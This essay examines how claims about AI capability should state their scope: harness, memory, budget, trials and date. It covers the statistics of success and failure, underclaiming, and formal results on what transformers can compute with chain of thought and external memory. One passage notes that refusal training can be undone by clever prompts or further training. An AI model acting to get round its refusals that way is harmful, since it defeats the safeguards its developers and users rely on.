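# How to state what an AI system can do, given limited evidence and limited memory

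## What a claim about AI capability has to state

A capability claim states that an AI system can or cannot do a kind of task. Two examples are "GPT-4 can pass the bar exam" and "language models cannot plan". Developers make such claims when they release a system, regulators write rules that depend on them, and people rely on them when deciding whether to hand over work, mostly without seeing the test. Many of the disputed claims concern large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and which people now use for tasks such as translation, legal research and programming.

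Evidence about what an AI system can do typically comes from giving one system a set of tasks, with particular software and time limits, and counting how often it succeeds. These circumstances are scope conditions, meaning that the result holds under them and that extending it further takes a separate argument. A writer who omits them when reporting a success makes an overclaim, which is a claim of more capability than the evidence supports. Omitting them when reporting a failure produces an underclaim, which either understates the system's capability or asserts a limit that the evidence does not establish.

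Overclaiming gets most of the attention, but the language-model researcher Samuel Bowman has argued that underclaiming also does damage. In *Rigor in AI*, Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) partly blame overblown claims on a narrow idea of rigor, under which researchers check that they applied their statistical and computational methods correctly but less often ask whether the findings support the conclusion. They treat reporting findings clearly and drawing sound inferences from them as separate duties. A paper can report a score correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it about what a system can or cannot do.

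### The parts of a claim

Suppose a company announces that its model can fix software bugs. A customer trying to judge whether it will fix their bugs needs to know at least the following.

| What to state | If a writer drops it after a success | If a writer drops it after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Weights: the exact version of the model, meaning the numbers that training fixed | Other models under the same product name inherit the credit | A newer version inherits an old version's failure |
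| Harness: the software around the model that feeds it inputs, gives it tools and decides what it remembers between steps | The model gets credit for the software | The model gets blame for the software |
| Memory: what the system keeps from one step or session to the next | Work done with notes passes for work done without them | Lost notes pass for lack of skill |
| Tools: search, code execution, databases | Looking up an answer passes for knowing it | Lack of a calculator passes for lack of mathematics |
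| Budget: time, computation, money, permitted attempts | One expensive success passes for routine work | A run that hit its limit passes for a dead end |
| Tasks: the rule that selected them | Textbook exercises stand in for professional work | A few odd cases stand in for a whole field |
| Success rule: who or what graded, and by what standard | A lenient grader inflates the result | A formatting quirk counts as a wrong answer |
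| Trials: how many, and how independent | One lucky run becomes a skill | A short run of failures becomes an impossibility |
| Date of the test | The claim outlives the setup that earned it | The claim outlives the weakness |

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, reduces much the same list to five fields: the object evaluated, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period. He uses "population" to mean a rule that determines which cases belong. A phrase like "legal tasks" leaves this field blank because it provides no such rule.

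The boundary between a model and its surroundings is partly a matter of convention. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the function that its weights compute. They count everything else as background conditions, including the hidden prompts and content filters that a company adds to its product. They also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that whatever evaluators hold fixed across every test may as well count as part of the model, and that a sufficiently elaborate harness makes a new model. A writer can use either convention but should state which, because the harness affects performance. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents that work over many steps, reports as a recurring finding that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness.

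The success rule often matters more than it appears to. ImageNet is a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring method) for recognising what is in a picture, and its main contest accepted an answer if the official label appeared anywhere among five guesses. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) give the example of a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer". The guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" earn full marks, while a list of two other schnauzer breeds, a terrier, a mailbox and a street sign earns nothing, even if the picture shows a dog sitting in a street. A success rule can also be too strict. Harding and Sharadin mention a coding test on which GPT-4 seemed to get worse between updates because of a superficial change in how it laid out its code.

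### Task length, context window and persistent memory

Memory is the part of a capability claim that writers most often leave vague, because three different properties have similar names. Task length is the number of decisions or actions a task takes from start to finish. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can take into account at once. Persistent memory is information that the whole system keeps outside the context window and can use in later steps or sessions.

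Chen and colleagues, who use the slightly wider term "long-term memory", point out that task length, context window size and memory between sessions vary independently. A system can complete a very long task with a short context window if the harness keeps summarising or discarding earlier material. A model with a very large window may retain nothing from one session to the next. A chat assistant can remember a user's preferences for months without handling a task longer than a few exchanges. Even "long-term" is ambiguous, since some researchers use it to mean "beyond this attempt at the task" and others "beyond this session with the user", and one attempt can span several sessions.

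The usual way to fit a long task into a short context window is compaction, which replaces older context with a summary when the window fills up. The summary can omit something that turns out to matter forty steps later. When a system loses track of a task three hours in, the cause might be the model's reasoning, the size of the window, a bad summary or a harness that discarded its notes, and the failure alone is not enough to tell which. An experimenter can find out by changing one of these and keeping the rest fixed. The effect is sometimes very large. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received widely different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark under two harnesses that kept memory in different ways.

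### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

If a system proved a theorem even once, with no leaked answer and no grading mistake, then it is possible for that system to prove it under those conditions. No number of failures can show that it is impossible. After twenty failures the question is still open, and simple arithmetic shows how much uncertainty remains.

If a system has an unknown success rate *p* on a kind of task, and the trials are independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 14%. This is the one-sided 95% upper bound, meaning that if the true rate were higher than 14%, 20 straight failures would occur less than 5% of the time. A system with a true success rate of 5% will fail 20 times in a row about 36% of the time. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 straight failures.

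Whether a 14% success rate matters depends on how easy it is to try again. Someone who can make ten independent attempts and recognise a good result has about a 78% chance of at least one success at that rate. "It failed every time we ran it" is therefore a weak assurance for software that an automatic test can check, or against a patient attacker.

Now let one of the 20 trials succeed. The exact 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%. Zero has dropped out, as it had to, because the thing happened. The rest of the range covers everything from a freak event to something one could expect on every fourth attempt, so the success has established possibility and left reliability almost unmeasured. For claims of reliability the asymmetry turns round. Twenty successes out of 20 still leave room for a failure rate of up to 14%, and a single failure refutes "always". Reynolds makes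 the same point about safety records: seeing no fabricated citation in 200 legal memos does not show that the rate is zero. (By the formula above, it could be as high as 1.5%.)

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training changes the reasoning of language models, defines capability by the probability of success under a fixed computing budget. It distinguishes tasks whose probability is practically zero from tasks whose probability passes a threshold for reliable solving, chosen to exclude lucky guesses. A task that a system solves once in 20 attempts may well fall in neither group. If two people have different thresholds in mind, they can agree on every number in a test and still disagree about whether the system "can" do the task, so a claim about capability should state its threshold.

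All of these bounds assume that errors are random, but many of a language model's errors are not. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluations need an explicit theory of capability. They treat the observed result on a question as the sum of the model's underlying ability on that question, random error, and the effects of phrasing, surrounding context, and settings such as the randomness of sampling. More trials average out the random error, but not the other effects if every trial uses the same prompt and settings. If an awkward prompt lowers the model's score by thirty percentage points, a thousand trials will give a very precise estimate of the lowered score, not of the model's underlying ability. Similarly, twenty runs of one question measure how the system behaves on that question but provide little evidence about how it would behave on twenty different ones.

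A single failure is weaker evidence of a missing capability than it seems. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats one failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, and lists possible causes that include accidental instability in the model's output, ambiguous wording and faults in the software that reads the answer. Under this approach, engineers should look for a stable pattern across a group of similar items before they call it a weakness and train against it.

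### What "trying" could mean for a model

Everything so far depends on what "valid" means. A system can succeed at a task without that success being evidence of the capability in question. If you tell a language model to answer 57 to whatever comes next, then ask it for 23 plus 34, it will give the right sum, but this doesn't show that it can add. Harding and Sharadin collect less artificial cases. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT, an early language model, owed much of its high score on tests of logical inference to crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell when they built examples on which these rules gave wrong answers. In another case, GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard dataset of causes and effects that researchers were using to test causal reasoning.

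Harding and Sharadin want an account of capability that excludes these coincidences. It should also allow that reliable success is better evidence than a single success, and that a poor performance is compatible with having the ability, as when a competent antiques appraiser misjudges a vase in bad light. They think most practitioners work with a simple view: a model can do X if there are some background conditions under which it reliably does X. This view fits elicitation, the prompting, tools, training and effort that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. For example, asking for step-by-step reasoning often raises scores sharply, which is naturally described as uncovering an ability the model already had. But on the simple view, the model that answers 57 when instructed to also counts as having the ability, since it too succeeds reliably under the right conditions.

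Their remedy is to define capability conditionally. Roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". More exactly, there must be some set of background conditions under which, reliably across the relevant tasks, the model's output succeeds at doing X if the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at doing X. They put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not mean to attribute a will to software, and they offer a behavioural test instead. An output counts as an attempt at addition if it changes when the tester changes the numbers but not when the tester only rewords the question. The model instructed to answer 57 fails this test, because changing 23 to 24 does not change its reply. An evaluator can then discard the non-attempts and measure success among the remaining outputs.

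The test works well for arithmetic but is hard to apply to translation, because almost any change to the input changes the correct output. It also cannot distinguish two capabilities that always produce identical behaviour, and when a model has memorised an answer, nobody knows how much a question must be reworded before it no longer matches the memorised version. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge these limits and suggest that researchers may sometimes have to look at the computation inside the model. They also warn that if a model "tries" on only a narrow range of tasks, success on those tasks is weak support for a general claim.

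Refusals raise a harder problem. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and on this account such training mostly changes how often the model "tries", not what would happen if it did. That fits the observation that clever prompts, or a little further training, bring the behaviour back. If training worked so well that no prompt could produce an attempt, it would seem right to call the ability gone, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. To fix this, Harding and Sharadin consider requiring that some action leading to success be practically available to the model, and they gauge availability by how likely the model is to produce that action. That brings back the question of the threshold.

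If a capability requires success only under "some set of background conditions", one working combination of prompt and tools is enough to establish it. Showing that a system lacks the capability would require testing every combination, which nobody can do. The paper's evaluation procedure gives a verdict of "not able" when no conditions work, but in practice that can only mean that none of the conditions the testers thought of worked. A claim about a particular deployment is easier to settle because the conditions are fixed. If a company's filter blocked every harmful output, the product would lack the ability to produce such output but the model inside would still have it, so a careful report would have to specify whether it was describing the product or the model.

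### From a score to a prediction

Psychologists and educational testers faced these difficulties long before machine learning researchers did. They developed validity theory, the study of which conclusions a test score justifies. The version most recent writers on AI use owes much to the measurement theorist Michael Kane, and it treats validity as a property of an inference from the score, not of the test itself. The conclusion follows from the score plus certain assumptions, so researchers have to state those assumptions and find evidence for them.

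Even estimating ability from test answers requires a theory. Jo and Wilson observe that averaging over questions assumes every question is equally informative about ability. Item response theory, the statistical method behind many modern adaptive exams, estimates ability from which questions a test-taker got right, accounting for how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. Two models with the same percentage correct can therefore receive different ability estimates.

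Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish the inferences needed to get from a score to its use, each with its own conditions. Generalization is the inference from the score on the test items to expected performance on new items of the same sort. It requires test items that are independent of the model, properly sampled and numerous enough. Extrapolation extends the result to other benchmarks and requires evidence that performance holds up there. Conceptualization extends it from benchmarks to the task people care about, such as image classification in general, and depends on whether the items and the scoring capture that task. Acting on the result requires a further argument about costs, fairness and side effects.

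A claim can be narrowed to fit the evidence and still be useful, as research on ImageNet shows. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. Tests on other image collections also found large drops and stable rankings. It would therefore be an overclaim to say that a model's error rate on ImageNet is its error rate on images generally. There is good support for the narrower claim that models which do better on ImageNet also tend to do better elsewhere, and Freiesleben and Zezulka judge it sufficient for tracking progress in the field.

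Their other case is one of underclaiming. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict how the lives of American teenagers had turned out, using 15 years of survey data on their families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model reached 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a parent's lay-off. These results support the conclusion that predictions from the data typically available are very likely to be poor, but they do not show that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. A large number of failures does not rule out a common cause, and all 160 models used the same data. It covered 4,242 families described by 12,942 variables, which is a small sample for so many variables. When other researchers interviewed 40 of the families, they found influences that the survey had never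 recorded, such as one girl's strong support network outside her immediate family. A separate study of people in their forties reached 0.53 for hourly wages on the same scale.

Reynolds argues that even if every step has good evidence behind it, the whole chain may still fail. He calls the property at issue projectibility, which is whether a particular extension from observed cases to unobserved ones is warranted. The idea comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who noticed that any set of observations fits many rival generalizations. Every emerald seen so far is green, but it is also "grue", a made-up predicate that applies to things examined before some future date if they are green and to things examined later if they are blue. The observations fit both predicates equally well, even though the two imply different colors for emeralds examined after that date. Similarly, a run of correct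 answers to legal questions fits both "good at legal reasoning" and "good at legal questions that come with the relevant text attached".

Even together, two sound studies can therefore miss a flaw in a product. In a hypothetical example from Reynolds, a model answers 90% of such questions correctly when the text is attached, and lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a product that searches a legal database. Neither figure measures how often the search misses a relevant case. If the product overlooks a controlling precedent on 20% of requests, and the reviewing lawyers aren't told to look for omissions, a fifth of the finished memos are defective even though both studies are correct. In a similar real case, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because they drew on trusted databases, but when Magesh and colleagues tested products from LexisNexis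 and Thomson Reuters, each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

Combining the results of two studies can give a wrong estimate even when both cover the same systems and requests. Suppose one study finds that a benchmark score predicts how many defects a system's drafts contain, and another finds that reviewers catch 90% of defects on average across all systems. Multiplying the predicted number of defects by the 10% that reviewers miss assumes that the catch rate is the same at every benchmark score. But high-scoring systems might mostly omit precedents, which reviewers overlook, while low-scoring ones mostly invent citations, which reviewers spot at once. The 90% average would then overstate the share of defects that reviewers catch for the high-scoring systems, so the calculation needs the catch rate for each level of benchmark score.

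It is often better to skip the chain and test the actual use. Reynolds describes a hypothetical law firm that will tolerate defects in at most 3% of memos after review, and that tests one frozen product on its own files. On requests about termination clauses, 1 of 200 memos is defective, which puts the upper bound on the defect rate at 2.35% and supports the claim that the product meets the firm's limit. When the testers plant irrelevant cases among the search results, 2 of 200 are defective and the bound rises to 3.11%, so the test neither supports nor refutes the claim. On requests about notice periods, 18 of 200 are defective and the claim fails. The firm can therefore use the product for one kind of request, with the review procedure and software version it tested, but it still doesn't know whether the model is good at legal reasoning.

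## Early claims about what language models cannot do

In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested the best reading-comprehension systems of the time on a modified version of SQuAD, a benchmark in which a system reads a passage and answers questions about it. They wrote a simple program that added distracting text to the passages. People coped with the additions, but many leading systems gave wrong answers. The finding was sound and lowered some inflated expectations, but researchers then cited it for years as a fact about language models in general, including models built after the test.

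### Old failures and new models

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) uses this case to show how researchers can keep citing a negative result after newer systems have replaced the ones it describes. For instance, an award-winning 2020 paper by Tal Linzen cited Jia and Liang to support a claim about how "current deep learning systems" behave on data unlike their training data. But ReasoNet, the best system in the 2017 test, predated modern pretraining, in which developers train a model on a large body of general text and then adapt it to a task. Zhou and colleagues later ran two pretrained models on the same altered passages. The scores below are F1, a measure from 0 to 100 of how well the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

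| Model | Year | Original passages | Altered passages, harder set | Altered passages, easier set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

The shortfall on the harder set fell from 61 points to 31 in two years. XLNet still scored 20 points lower on those passages than on the originals, so it was correct to write in 2019 that distracting text hurts reading systems. It was an underclaim to assume that newer models failed as badly as those tested in 2017. Bowman knew of no results on this data for models released after 2019, so he could not say how much of the weakness remained when he wrote.

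Careful studies of a model's weaknesses come out well after the paper that announced its successes. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of NAACL 2021, a language-processing conference. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT. The median lag was nearly three years. Someone who surveys such a literature compares the successes of this year's models with the failures of much older ones, which can be far weaker. On a set of commonsense questions about what a pronoun refers to, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a later model with nearly the same architecture, reached 96%.

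Test writers can also guarantee failure by how they choose questions. To build an adversarially collected test set, they try questions on a particular model and keep the ones it gets wrong. That model scores zero by construction, and similar models also do badly, regardless of their ability. Because people often disagree about how to interpret a sentence, one could even build a set on which a careful human annotator would score zero. These sets help researchers find gaps in training data, but the absolute score on one does not measure ability. Bowman found papers that cited such scores without mentioning how the questions were chosen, including one that used them to conclude that language models ignore negation.

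He also traces how later papers used an argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020). They held that a system trained only on the form of language, without access to anything the words refer to, cannot in principle learn meaning. This follows if meaning is a relation between words and a world outside language. But we can't predict from it how well such a system will translate or answer questions, because the input and output of those tasks are both text. Later papers nevertheless cited the argument as if Bender and Koller had measured a defect in particular models. One used it to motivate a new training technique, even though the retrained model would still have learned from form alone.

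Bowman thinks that this kind of error does harm, even when the motive is to counter hype. Suppose researchers tell a company that the model it uses to screen job applications understands nothing, but its managers can see that the model serves their purposes. The managers then have little reason to listen when the same researchers warn that the model is biased. That warning may still be correct, because a system can be useful to its operator and harm other people. Underclaiming also makes it harder to prepare for the effects of more capable systems on jobs, surveillance and disinformation, or for the catastrophic risks that some researchers expect from them. Researchers with false beliefs about their own tools will also spend time on problems that have already been solved.

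His main remedy is a rule that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is significantly less capable than the current best, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or one like it. He does not ask for a matching rule for successes, arguing that developers tend to reproduce a success in the next generation of models and to remove a failure. He also wants analysis tools that work on new models without adaptation, benchmarks good enough that a high score can be trusted, and better forecasts of what larger models will do. The rule covers the weights, the date and, to some extent, the choice of tasks. It leaves out memory, tools and budget, which mattered less in 2021, when a test typically asked one model one question.

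An early reader of Bowman's paper accepted its criticisms but disputed its explanation that underclaiming is a misguided response to hype. The reader replied that academics underclaim in fields without hype, because a new method looks better beside a weak predecessor and because authors copy descriptions of old results without checking them. Some of Bowman's examples fit this explanation better than his, since saying that language models cannot do something and then presenting one that can would be a strange way to dampen enthusiasm for them. Bowman largely agreed and conceded that his framing was too charitable to some authors.

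The disagreement matters because an author who wants a rival model to look weak can follow Bowman's rule exactly and still test that model poorly. In 2021, Delphi, a model trained on a very large set of moral judgements, scored 91% on its developers' test, while GPT-3 scored 52%, about what guessing would achieve. But GPT-3 had to answer in an unfamiliar format without any examples. With a few examples in the prompt, it scored about 84%.

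### Competence, performance and nested sentences

Unequal tests are also a problem when researchers compare models with people, and a distinction from linguistics helps here. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Performance also depends on memory, attention and distraction, which Chomsky set aside when describing what speakers know.

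Most people lose track of the sentence "The report that the lawyer that the client hired wrote was short" when they first hear it. With pencil and paper, they can work out that the client hired the lawyer, the lawyer wrote the report and the report was short. A rule of English lets speakers put one clause inside another, and they can apply it repeatedly. In Chomsky's view, people who lose track of such sentences know the rule but don't have enough working memory to follow the result.

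A comparison is unfair if it treats people's mistakes as lapses of performance and a model's mistakes as proof that it lacks competence. But the distinction between performance and competence could excuse any failure if nobody had to support it with evidence. If the errors go away when the speaker or model gets more memory, more time or clearer instructions, that is evidence for a performance explanation.

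Nested sentences became a test case for language models because many linguists regard the ability to handle them as a hallmark of human language. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are", the outer verb "are" has to agree with "keys", and the inner verb "holds" has to agree with "man". Recurrent networks, an earlier type of language model, had performed below chance on the inner pair. In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues tested eight models based on the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The models were nearly perfect when the inner verb was close to its noun. The dispute was about sentences with extra words between the two, such as "near the cabinet", where people seemed to do better than the models.

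*Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* re-examined a comparison between people and language models. The people had received training on the task, and the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a short prompt to make up for this, their results improved enough to cast doubt on the supposed human advantage.

The prompt may have taught the models something instead of revealing what they already knew. The training that people received may have done the same for them, so this possibility does not justify comparing trained people with unprompted models. The tests with and without a prompt do answer different questions, however. The test without a prompt shows how a model treats such a sentence in ordinary text, while the test with one gives better evidence of whether the model can track nested agreement at all.

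### What a transformer can compute, with and without memory

Chomsky's idealised speaker has unlimited memory. Mathematicians who study transformers must also choose how much memory to allow, and their conclusions about what a transformer can compute depend heavily on that choice.

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes it through a fixed number of layers to produce the next token. If the model has to answer at once, the number of operations it can perform one after another does not increase with the length of the input, so it cannot carry out long chains of dependent steps. The formal name for this limit is TC⁰, the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve when their gates can count and the number of gates grows only polynomially with the length of the input. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially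 all known results place transformers that answer without intermediate steps in this class.

If some widely held conjectures about computation are correct, TC⁰ excludes several problems that sound easy. These include deciding whether a network of one-way streets has a route between two points, and tracking the state of a machine with a fixed set of internal states as it reads an input of any length. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) adds evaluating arithmetic expressions and checking whether a given grammar can generate a given sentence.

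These limits hold for every setting of the weights, so no training can overcome them. But they rule out only exact solutions that work at every input length. A one-pass transformer might still be right about every street network with up to 20 junctions, and about most larger ones. The results also assume that the model answers immediately, and people leave out this condition more often than any other when they repeat them.

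In practice, a model can first generate a chain of thought, intermediate tokens that become part of its input. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much this adds to what the model can compute depends on how the number of intermediate steps grows with the input length *n*.

| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
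| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Only problems that need a logarithmic amount of memory, which probably still excludes the one-way street problem |
| Proportional to *n* | Follow any finite-state machine |
| Proportional to *n*² | Solve the one-way street problem |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Behind the table is a pair of bounds. Write CoT(*t*) for the problems that some transformer can solve with *t* intermediate steps, where *t* may depend on *n*. Then

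TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ SPACE(*t* + log *n*).

TIME and SPACE refer to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which have a finite list of rules and an unlimited tape to write on. The left side means that a transformer can imitate *t* steps of a Turing machine by generating about *t* tokens. The right side means that a transformer generating *t* tokens can do no more than a Turing machine can with about *t* cells of tape.

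The construction assumes an idealised form of attention (the operation a transformer uses to look up earlier tokens), a slight change to the standard architecture, and numerical precision that increases slowly with length. It also assumes that each new token can draw on everything before it, so the context window must hold the whole chain. Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large model a polynomial number of times is probably impractical. For an input of *n* = 1,000 tokens, *n*² steps would produce a million tokens.

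Real context windows have a fixed size. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) points out that a deterministic language model with a bounded input is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. This limit is less severe than it may sound, because the number of states is enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a window of 4,096 tokens can have about 10 to the power of 19,247 different contents. A laptop is also a finite automaton in this sense, because its memory is finite. The limit matters when a task needs more storage than the window provides, and adding storage is the remedy in that case.

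Schuurmans added memory as a dictionary outside the model, in which each name has a stored value. One entry always contains the next prompt. In each cycle, the harness fetches this prompt, fills in any stored values it refers to and sends it to the model. The harness then uses simple pattern-matching to find assignments in the output, such as an instruction to store a 1 in cell 42, and carries them out. One of these assignments determines the prompt for the next cycle.

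Schuurmans used this setup to make Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, imitate a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine's program. The machine has 15 states and two tape symbols, which gives 30 combinations. In one state it acts the same way on both symbols, so only 29 different prompts can occur. He turned off the randomness in the model's output and tested all 29, and the model answered each correctly. This is a rare case in which a finite test supports a claim about unlimited computation, because the test covered every prompt the model would have to answer. He did not change the model's weights, but the memory had to be unlimited.

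It is debatable how much credit the model deserves for this. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), by Schuurmans and colleagues, concedes that the earlier result is weaker because external pattern-matching did part of the work. The newer paper's system works without it, applying 2,027 rules to a string of symbols, reading from the front and adding to the end. Something still has to store the string, which can grow far beyond the model's context window.

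### How large the window has to be

If every step of a computation leaves a token behind, the window has to be as long as the computation. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, prove that it only has to be as long as the workspace. For any *s*(*n*) that is at least *n*,

WINDOW[*s*(*n*)] = SPACE[*s*(*n*)].

The left side is the class of yes-or-no problems that a transformer with a fixed number of parameters and fixed numerical precision can solve with a window proportional to *s*(*n*). The right side is the class that a Turing machine can solve with tape proportional to *s*(*n*). In the proof, the window works as a queue. At each step the oldest token drops out and a new one enters, so the contents of the tape keep circulating. Imitating *t* steps of a Turing machine takes on the order of *t* × *s*(*n*) tokens.

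Many problems need far less space than time. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, a solution may take an enormous number of moves, but the solver only has to track a modest amount of information at any moment. The equation also implies a limit. If a problem needs more workspace than the context window allows, a model can't solve it, whatever its weights, unless something outside the window stores the rest.

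*PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that saves space by having its finished working deleted. For each sub-problem, the model generates an opening marker, its working, a separator, the answer and a closing marker. As soon as the closing marker appears, the software deletes everything in that sequence except the answer. Sub-problems can contain further sub-problems. Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer with this rule can imitate a Turing machine that takes *T* steps and uses *S* cells of tape, with a number of tokens proportional to *T* and a context proportional to *S*. The construction waits until the context is more than twice as long as the summary that will replace it, to avoid wasting time on constant summaries. Li and Wang point out that the proof still requires a model whose size in bits grows with the input.

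Yang and colleagues also trained models on tasks including Einstein's puzzle, in which the solver uses clues about five houses to work out who owns the fish. They trained the same small model design (25 million parameters and a 2,048-token window) once with the erasing rule and once with an ordinary chain of thought, then tested each version on 100 new puzzles.

| Puzzle size | Ordinary chain of thought | With erasing |
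|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 99% |
| 4 × 4 | 34% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 25% | 97% |

The 25% is close to guessing, but without erasing, the working for a 5 × 5 puzzle ran to as many as 151,192 tokens, about 74 times the length of the window, and the experimenters cut off whatever did not fit. With erasing, the longest context was 3,335 tokens. If the memory condition were left out, the 25% would look like evidence that small transformers cannot do this kind of reasoning. Very small models failed with either method, so memory was not the only factor. The model was also trained on 10,000 puzzles whose worked solutions came from a conventional program, so its success is evidence about this puzzle and this training. *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* (2026) proposes combining the erasing rule with a store outside the window.

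People often summarize results like these as "transformers are Turing-complete", meaning that transformers can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management*, object that most of the proofs don't describe one fixed system. Those proofs let the context window or the numerical precision grow with the input, which amounts to using a bigger transformer for longer problems. Cui, Wei and He include Li and Wang's proof in this group because its window grows, even though its weights do not. Li and Wang state that condition in the first sentence of their abstract, so the overclaim comes from people repeating the title without the condition.

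Cui, Wei and He then fix the weights, the precision and the context window, and vary only how the system manages its context. If it relies on compaction, it has a constant amount of memory and cannot reliably check whether two strings of arbitrary length are identical. There are only finitely many possible summaries, so some different strings must share a summary, and the system cannot tell them apart. If the system instead adds each new token to the end of a queue and drops one from the front, its memory is proportional to the length of the input. With an external memory that it can read and write, it is Turing-complete.

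The result about compaction describes a system that relies on compaction alone, but coding assistants that compact their context usually also save files and run programs. Cui, Wei and He remark that if the harness can run Python, the whole system is Turing-complete regardless of the model. In that case the universality comes from Python, and it would be a mistake to credit the model with it.

### Why a possible construction is not a trained model

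The theorems about what transformers can do are existence proofs. They specify weights that would carry out the computation, but do not show that training on text would ever produce those weights. An impossibility theorem covers all weights, including trained ones, provided that its other conditions hold. It would be an overclaim to conclude from the universality results that a commercial chatbot can execute any algorithm, and an underclaim to conclude from the one-pass limit that a model with room for intermediate steps cannot find a route through a network.

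Cui, Wei and He make a similar point when they ask theorists to supplement these proofs with explicit resource budgets and results about learning. A model may be able to compute a function in principle but never learn the procedure, or learn one that works only on inputs like its training examples. The proofs also assume that every step is correct. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, with independent errors and no way to correct them, a computation of 1,000 steps is right about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 steps is right about once in 22,000 attempts.

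Schuurmans's experiment avoids some of these problems because it used an existing model, but he describes the model's behaviour as brittle. Some other models he tried did not work, and the prompts took effort to design. Flan-U-PaLM could follow an instruction like "if this, then that" but not reliably one that added "otherwise do something else", so he rewrote the program to avoid the second form. He wanted to use a universal machine with fewer states, but it needed three conditions per state, which he could not get to work without complicated workarounds. By Bowman's rule, anyone who cites these observations should say that they concern a model from 2022. They still illustrate how a system can be proved universal and yet be unreliable at a task that any beginner in programming can do.

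### An argument that general intelligence is impossible for machines

Some sceptics argue for limits that more memory or better training could not remove. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend their earlier book's thesis that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. In outline, they argue that computers execute algorithms, and that algorithms implement mathematical models. In their view, a complex system produces human intelligence: the human organism in its natural and social environment. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, so they conclude that no program can reproduce the behaviour these systems generate.

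The formal part of the argument uses ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average over many players grows by 5% per round, since (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But a single player who keeps playing will typically lose about 5% per round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human behaviour and its environment are non-ergodic in a much more intractable way. Machine learning can guarantee good performance only if new data come from the same distribution as the training data. They argue that this condition fails in a non-ergodic world, so success in training and testing guarantees nothing about the future.

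They consider two theoretical replies. The first is that a large enough neural network can provably approximate any continuous function. They answer that the proofs do not show that training will find the right network and cover only a fixed function on a bounded domain, while intelligent behaviour may not be a fixed function. The second reply is that the brain is a physical system, and a universal quantum computer could simulate any such system. They answer that this is a conjecture about physics, and that a simulation would also need the equations and initial state of some 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can obtain.

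Little of this argument depends on memory. Landgrebe and Smith state that it is not about speed or hardware, and they accept that a computer could run an adequate model of the brain if anyone had one. The universality results do not refute them, because those results show that a transformer with enough memory can execute any algorithm it is given, whereas Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone could obtain the relevant algorithm.

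Memory does affect the step about training data, because that step treats the model as a fixed function after training. A system with persistent memory can record what is new in its surroundings and act on it later, so its behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the system also learned how to use its notes from the old data. Even so, testing a system without memory would not be a fair way to judge whether machines can cope with change.

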